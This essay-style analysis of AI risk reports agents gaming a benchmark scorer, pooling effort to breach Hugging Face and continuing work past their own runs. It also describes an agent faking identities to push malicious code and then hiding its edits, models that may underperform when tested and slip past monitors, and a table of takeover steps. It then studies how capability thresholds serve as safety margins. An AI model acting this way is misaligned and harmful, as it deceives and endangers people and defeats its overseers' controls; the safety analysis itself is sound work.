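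### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found they could leave messages on a system they all used to install software.

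For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They report that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it.

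Agents overcame several of their individual limits by sharing messages. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, so its work continued after its own run ended. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

The agents didn't need a long plan either, because each stage of the attack built on the latest discovery. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet, and the next morning it found a way to read the company's private files. After a second agent confirmed the discovery, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already on the board quickly joined in, hundreds of them abandoning other work. Many specialised in one part of the attack.

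A lone agent, however able, could not have run some of the group's experiments. An agent shuts down after it submits its answer, so it can't watch the scorer at work. Several agents near the end of their budgets left behind scripts that would report on the scorer to the others, at some risk to their own results. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

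Yet the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and they may not have needed one. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI was not running. This fits the earlier point that copies of one model add labour but little judgement.

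Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, expects companies that automate AI research to have swarms hundreds of times larger. A larger swarm might waste even more effort on a shared mistake, but it would also be harder to supervise. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told the same hearing that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and they warn that this may have made the attackers look better coordinated than they were.

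### How much one refusal proves

The second incident involved persuasion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated computer networks in 122 runs, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

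In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. AISI is also unsure how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

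One refusal reveals little about how often such an approach would work. If half of all maintainers would have approved the code, a single attempt would still fail half the time. Cheap attempts can also make up for a low success rate, as in the earlier example of an AI that backs 200 bids for power. With probability *p* of success per attempt, *n* independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

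1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose one approach in 500 works, so *p* is 0.2 per cent. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,500 independent attempts have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. For the same reason, researchers would need about 1,500 refusals in a row to be 95 per cent confident that *p* was below 0.2 per cent.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the effect on the chance of success varies. Suppose one maintainer in 500 would always approve the code and the rest never would. 1,500 attempts on different maintainers would still have about a 95 per cent chance of success, but 1,500 attempts on the same one would have a 0.2 per cent chance.

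A failed attempt can also raise the alarm. If each failure has probability *q* of provoking a response that ends the whole campaign, the chance of success before that happens is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*),

however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. With *p* at 0.2 per cent and *q* at only 1 per cent, that is about 17 per cent. If *q* rises to 10 per cent, it falls to 2 per cent. People who report suspicious approaches can therefore protect others as well as themselves, provided somebody acts on the reports. In the AISI case, an alert about unusual network traffic led staff to stop every run within an hour.

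Agents can also make later attempts more likely to succeed. One of AISI's agents left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. At Hugging Face, one agent found working passwords, which helped hundreds of other agents.

Attempts may also share a cause. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The average of one incident in 47,000 runs is misleading because the danger was concentrated in runs where someone had misconfigured the test environment, which let the models get onto the internet.

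Success also depends on whether a model makes the attempt. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training has improved or because the models know they are being tested. If the models behave better because they recognise tests, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Incidents have also continued. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in an outside evaluation probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private data.

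### What people have done with ordinary abilities

Human attackers have succeeded with the approach that failed in AISI's test. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to XZ Utils, a free compression program that most Linux systems include. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that its one volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and urged him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a hidden way into other people's computers.

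About a month later, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to the new version. By then, that version had reached mostly test releases of Linux systems. If he had not investigated the delay, it might have spread to servers around the world.

Hiding the malicious code took considerable technical skill, but gaining control of the project took only useful work, a few complaints and more than two years of patience. An AI could do the same on hundreds of projects at once if it could keep up its false identities for that long. The July incidents lasted only days, so we can't tell from them whether current agents can keep up false identities for years.

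XZ Utils was a near miss, but other simple deceptions have done damage. In 2023, intruders got into the computer systems of the casino company MGM Resorts, reportedly by phoning its help desk and posing as an employee. The company put the cost at about $100 million.

Ordinary human abilities have been enough for wars and genocides, but the people responsible usually controlled a state or an army. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on an enormous scale and had trained scientists and a great deal of money, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people.

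Aum's failure is relevant to fears that AI will help terrorists. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* reports that in a test by the US Government Accountability Office, four popular chatbots produced, within 12 hours, information useful for planning attacks. OpenAI said the test used an older version of ChatGPT. Aum had far more expert help than the chatbots gave and still fell well short of its aims, which suggests that such an attack requires more than information. A system that could guide people through practical failures, as an experienced colleague does, would remove more of the difficulty.

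### From a breach to a catastrophe

A sceptic can reply that people contained both July incidents and that neither set of agents was trying to cause a disaster. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe.

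However, luck played a part in containing the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Wijk and colleagues report that agents overloaded the shared software system on 4 July and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, erased the messages stored on the system and restarted its tests on 7 July, but agents were communicating there again the next day. Early on 12 July many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and that intrusion continued after 13 July.

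Even so, an AI would have to do much more to kill millions of people or take control of a country than to steal a company's data, and some of the further steps do seem to need the disputed abilities.

| Further step | Disputed ability it may need | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Stay hidden for months while people investigate | Long plans that anticipate the investigators | Patience, or activity too large for anyone to read |
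| Keep running after the operators shut it down | Some planning, and help from people outside | Stolen or earned money to rent computers |
| Get people to do physical work | Persuading them to act against their own interests | Payment, or work whose purpose they don't know |
| Produce a weapon that could kill millions | Insight into unsolved technical problems | An existing design and experts willing to help |
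| Hold power against governments and their AI systems | Long-range strategy and leadership of many people | An ally who already has power, or a crisis |

The sceptic's case is weakest for the second and third steps, since people already rent computers and hire strangers over the internet. It is strongest for the last step, where an AI trying to hold power would face opponents who knew about it and could change their plans. None of the evidence from cyber tests, forecasting contests or short conversations shows that AI can beat such opponents. The weapon step is harder to judge, because it depends on how much remains to be discovered and how much an attacker could copy.

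The number of steps also affects how much repeated attempts help. Suppose each of the five steps has a 10 per cent chance of success, and any failure sends the AI back to the beginning. Each complete attempt then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and a thousand attempts have only about a 1 per cent chance of producing one. If the AI can instead retry a failed step without losing its progress, up to 30 independent tries at each step give it about an 80 per cent chance of completing all five.

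Both sets of figures are invented, but they suggest that limits might still protect people from attacks that are hard to repeat after a failure. Agents could keep probing Hugging Face because a failed attempt had little consequence for them. A failed attempt to seize a government is much harder to repeat, because the survivors know which agents made it and can cut off their electricity.

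## Can a measured limit serve as a safety margin?

If some attacks need abilities that AI systems lack, developers could measure how far short each system falls and treat the gap as a safety margin. AI companies already do this for several kinds of harm. The margin's reliability depends on how well tests find what a system can do and how quickly the gap closes.

### The inability argument

The inability argument is the claim that a system is safe because it lacks an ability that the harm requires. In its strongest form, it keeps two premises of the general argument that limits protect people: the harm requires ability A at level X, and nothing else can do the work of A. Instead of a permanent ceiling, it has two premises about a particular system:

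1. The best available elicitation finds that the system is well below X.
2. The system will stay below X until the next test.

If all four premises are true, the system can't cause the harm before the next test. This claim is much more modest than saying AI will never reach X, because the limit only has to last for months. It also doesn't depend on what the system wants or who is using it. A model that can't write a working program won't break into a bank's computers, even if it is hostile or a criminal has stolen it.

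*Safety Cases* gave the argument its name and usual structure. The system must be incapable of the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the strategies that users or the system might try. For each strategy, the team designs proxy tasks so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real strategy. The developer then trains the system on those tasks and checks that it still fails.

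If a model still fails after training on human demonstrations, that is strong evidence that it can't follow the strategies it was shown. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of a limit, because the model may never have produced a success to learn from. In the star-graph experiments, models that learned nothing from final answers alone learned quickly once their training included the steps.

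The developer also has to show that the system will remain incapable while people use and modify it, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers. *Safety Cases* predicts that the second point will be difficult to show, because no red team will discover the best scaffolding for every task. The conclusion holds only for a stated period, after which the developer has to make the case again.

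*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to an AI that tries to manipulate employees of the company that built it. A direct version of the argument relies on tests of whether the model can manipulate people. The paper suggests, as one standard, 99 per cent confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1 per cent of the time on each task. Meeting this standard is expensive because the tests need human participants. Even if every attempt failed, testers would need about 4,600 independent attempts per task, because a model that succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time would still have about a 1 per cent chance of failing them all (0.999^4,600). With one attempt per person, the 10,101 people in Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments would have been enough for two tasks.

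An indirect version takes fewer resources and tests for abilities that manipulation seems to require, such as planning, working out what other people believe and want, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running). Dassanayake and colleagues consider this version weaker because it assumes that the list of abilities covers every way of manipulating someone. Strength in one ability can also make up for weakness in another. For example, a model that understands people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. They therefore recommend cautious thresholds, with a buffer for improvements after release.

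### How developers use thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the inability argument company policy. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If a model reaches none of these levels and none of the lower ones that the company also tracks, the company treats its risk as acceptable because the model should lack the abilities such harm requires. The company also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn it when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

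Google DeepMind's critical level for manipulation is the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls this level exploratory and says manipulation research is at an early stage. It recommends only moderately strict security for a model that reaches the level, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

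For cyberattacks, the margin has shrunk quickly. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to Google's model card, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Eight months later, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for help with biological weapons. It also could not rule out a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness. The company's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, lists no threshold for manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating parts of the work.

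So for one model at one time, measured limits still supported the inability argument for some harms but no longer for others. The warning about situational awareness also weakens the indirect argument about manipulation. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues could still write that leading models had only basic knowledge of themselves.

OpenAI has taken a different approach to persuasion. Its first framework rated persuasion from low to critical, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company stopped evaluating persuasion specifically, although its recent models had already reached "medium", as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. According to OpenAI's *Updating our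 Preparedness Framework*, the company will deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. The change left OpenAI without a level of persuasiveness at which it had promised to act. Soon afterwards, AI out-persuaded expert humans in experiments. In OpenAI's defence, nobody knows what level of persuasiveness should trigger action, and Google DeepMind's definition doesn't include a number either. Companies still disagree about whether to test for persuasion, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that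 the company was revising the framework, so its list of risk areas may change again.

OpenAI did have a threshold for cyberattacks, and its model Astra crossed it. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold did lead to stronger safeguards before release. But OpenAI learned that Astra had crossed it only after building the model, so it had no margin left in which to prepare.

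Alert thresholds are supposed to prevent that, but the company that sets them can also raise them. Google DeepMind may do so when a model reaches a threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level. The change could be a reasonable correction if the threshold was too low, but people outside the company would struggle to tell whether it was justified. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the updated framework an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

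### Tests show the least a model can do

A model that passes a test has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the test may not have brought it out. A test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, while a safety margin requires an upper bound. Google DeepMind warns that other people may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than the company puts into testing for them.

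*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses published results to estimate how much extra computing power in training would match the gains from tools, prompts, scaffolding and similar methods applied after training. Most of the methods were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The gains applied to particular tasks, though, so they can't simply be multiplied together.

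The size of the gain also depends on who is trying to improve the model. METR reported in *Measuring the Impact of Post-Training Enhancements* (2024) that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had raised its success on agent tasks by 26 percentage points. METR's own improvements to prompts and tools added only eight points, which could have been due to chance. An outside tester who gains little from prompting may therefore wrongly conclude that the model has little room to improve.

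Tests for dangerous abilities have missed much of what models can do. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* reported a best result of 29 per cent on a set of school-level hacking problems. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reached 95 per cent in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, using only ordinary prompts, tools and repeated attempts. They had newer models, so better elicitation explains only part of the difference.

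ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, offers a cleaner comparison. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on it with two sets of supporting software. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Neither this gain nor GPT-5's gains on long documents with the recursive system required retraining.

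Models may also deliberately underperform when they recognise they are being tested. And testing one agent can miss what a group can do, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed when they combined their discoveries.

### How long measured limits have lasted

Even an accurately measured limit protects people only while it lasts. METR's time horizons are the longest record of such a limit. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. For GPT-5, in August 2025, the figure was 214 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in a March 2026 test. METR corrected its method between the last two measurements, which lowered recent results by up to 20 per cent, a small effect compared with the increase.

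The doubling time varies with the period and the measure. METR's horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days when measured from 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time for the 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

Scores rose even more abruptly on two benchmarks that had looked out of reach. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, the best score was 0.5 per cent when the benchmark was released in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent less than six months later.

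None of these tests measures danger, and the mathematics scores are not strictly comparable. The original set had 50 problems and the corrected one has 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) says the correction dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A correct solution gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so errors in the test may account for part of the limit measured in 2025.

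A score near zero also suggests a larger safety margin than there is. As in the star-graph puzzles, a model may fail a hard problem every time even though it can do most of what the problem requires. A modest improvement may then let it solve many such problems at once. The gap between 0.5 per cent and a dangerous score is therefore a poor guide to how many months remain before models reach it.

All three tests are also at least partly too easy to measure current limits. METR calls results above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. With OpenAI's features, Astra also scores close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3. Once models pass nearly everything in a test, it can't support an inability argument, and testers have to build a harder test before they can measure the remaining margin.

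Some limits have moved more slowly. Extra training compute added little to persuasiveness, and larger transformers planned only slightly further ahead in the star-graph experiments. The record of time horizons and benchmarks is a reason to give every safety margin an expiry date, though the right date depends on the ability.

### How to calculate the length of a margin

Suppose that a measured ability *M* doubles every *d* months and becomes dangerous at *X*. If good elicitation would multiply the measured ability by *g*, the margin lasts

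*T* = *d* × log₂(*X* / (*g* × *M*)) months.

Suppose a model can complete 3.1-hour tasks with 80 per cent success, a certain harm would require a horizon of 40 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. If the testers have drawn out everything the model can do, so that *g* is 1, the horizon must grow about 12.9-fold to reach 40 hours. That takes about 3.7 doublings, so the margin lasts about 15 months. If the testers have understated the model's ability fourfold, its true horizon is already 12.4 hours and the margin lasts about seven months.

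The doubling time is close to the published estimates, but the 40-hour horizon and the fourfold understatement are assumptions. No study has shown that any catastrophe becomes possible at that horizon, and the elicitation studies measured scores and computing power, which do not convert directly into hours. The table shows how much the answer depends on such choices.

| Assumptions | Months left |
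|---|---|
| As in the example (danger at 40 hours, doubling every four months, *g* = 1) | 15 |
| Ability understated fourfold | 7 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 11 |
| Doubling every seven months | 26 |
| Danger at 160 hours | 23 |
| Danger at 10 hours | 7 |
| Danger at 10 hours and ability understated fourfold | None; the model is already past it |

Because ability grows exponentially in this model, doubling every four months, large errors in *X* change the date relatively little. Estimates that the harm requires 40 or 160 hours of work differ by a factor of four, but the dates they imply are only eight months apart. This helps whoever has to set a policy without knowing *X*, but it also means that a generous margin adds little extra time. A fourfold margin can keep a bridge safe for decades because the weight of lorries grows far more slowly.

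The margin also depends on the success rate required, because an attacker who can retry a failed task doesn't need 80 per cent reliability. If the same model could do 16-hour tasks half the time, and doing 40-hour tasks half the time were enough to cause the harm, only about five months would remain.

The formula can also be turned round to set an alert threshold. To be safe for the *t* months until the next test, the measured ability has to be below

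*X* / (*g* × 2^(*t*/*d*)).

If danger begins at 40 hours, the measurement understates the model's limit fourfold, and the developer tests every six months, the threshold is about 3.5 hours. The model in the example, at 3.1 hours, narrowly passes. If the developer tests once a year, the threshold drops to 1.25 hours and the model fails.

Frequent testing is therefore one of the easiest ways to make a margin more reliable, and rapid releases provide regular occasions for it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had published results for Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November 2026, less than two months after Google announced Argon and less than three after OpenAI began releasing the first GPT-6 Astra. But testing only at releases misses improvements that users make in between, and the test must stay reliable across the whole margin. In the example, a test that is unreliable above 16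 hours could not measure what is left of the margin in the last five of the 15 months.

A margin is also only useful if people prepare while it lasts. *Safety Cases* expects developers to move from inability arguments to control arguments, which accept that a system could do harm and rely on safeguards to stop it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* adds that the stakes will be higher by then, so developers need to work on these alternatives early.

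OpenAI has begun to make this change. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of protection for the company's most capable models, including training without live internet access and monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and says the new requirements slow its releases. Constantin estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent more computing. OpenAI introduced many of these measures only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it does not seem to have used the earlier margin to prepare for that kind of attack.

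### Which kinds of limit make good margins

The calculation is based on steady growth in ability. That assumption fits limits of present skill better than the other kinds of limit, which can stay fixed for years and then disappear within a day.

| Kind of limit | Who can remove it | How fast | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or logical | Nobody, though a system may find a way round it | Never; a way round could come at any time | Only if someone recognised the way round |
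| Environmental | Whoever supplies better data, tools or access | Years for a new particle accelerator, minutes for a password | Usually for large equipment; often not for access |
| Architectural | A developer who can train or convert a model | Typically months, with a new design | The developer would; outsiders only if it published the design |
| Present skill | The developer, users or an attacker with the model's weights | Days for a better prompt, months for a new model | Perhaps not until someone used the ability |

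The most durable limits, such as the minimum energy that computation needs, tend to be the furthest from the level of capability that would be dangerous. A limit on a model's present skill may lie just below what an attack needs, where it would be most useful as a safety margin, but almost anyone with the model can try to raise it.

Environmental limits vary more than the others in how easily they can be removed. Nobody can remove chaos from the weather, but a misconfigured test can accidentally give a model internet access, as happened when Claude models broke into three real organisations. Lack of internet access can protect people from a very capable model, but a developer who relies on it needs to monitor the connection as well as the model.

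A developer can't withdraw an open model's weights after publishing them, even if someone later finds a better way to use the model. An argument that the model is safe because it lacks some ability therefore has to hold for as long as people keep copies, and tools and scaffolding will keep improving in that time. An argument that holds only until the next test isn't enough, because nobody could act on a problem that the test found.

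### Keeping a limit on purpose

Architectural limits fall between these extremes, because they last as long as developers choose to keep them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to preserve one such limit by avoiding recurrent designs, so that models still have to write down long reasoning where people can read it.

Opaque serial depth has an advantage over any test of skill because it is an upper bound, and no prompt can make the network deeper. A test can miss skill that a better prompt would reveal, which is the main weakness of elicitation. The limit also doesn't depend on models staying weak, so they can become more useful without losing it.

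Mowshowitz's account of Argon gives this idea some support. He reports that the model's chain of thought is readable by default. He also reports that Argon can often get past a monitor when it has a reason to, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. A monitor would then be most useful where the reasoning is longest. He quotes Google as saying that it avoids training models directly against its monitors because that could teach them to hide what the monitors look for. A policy of keeping the design would therefore also need to avoid such training, because a model with an ordinary transformer's depth can still learn to write misleading text.

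The main arguments against keeping the limit are cost and competition. Looped models may match ordinary ones with much less computing power, so a company that refuses to use them could fall behind one that doesn't. If its rivals build deeper models anyway, it will have given up that efficiency for a safety margin that covers only its own systems. Even a company that accepts the principle may loosen the limit a little with each model, as OpenAI did when it used some looping in Astra, and it may not be obvious which step goes too far.

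An agreement among developers would reduce that pressure, and a maximum depth would be easier to check than most promises about AI. Inspectors could calculate the depth without guessing how hard an attacker might try to elicit a hidden skill. They would still need to see the design, which companies usually keep secret, and to confirm that the model in use was the one they inspected.
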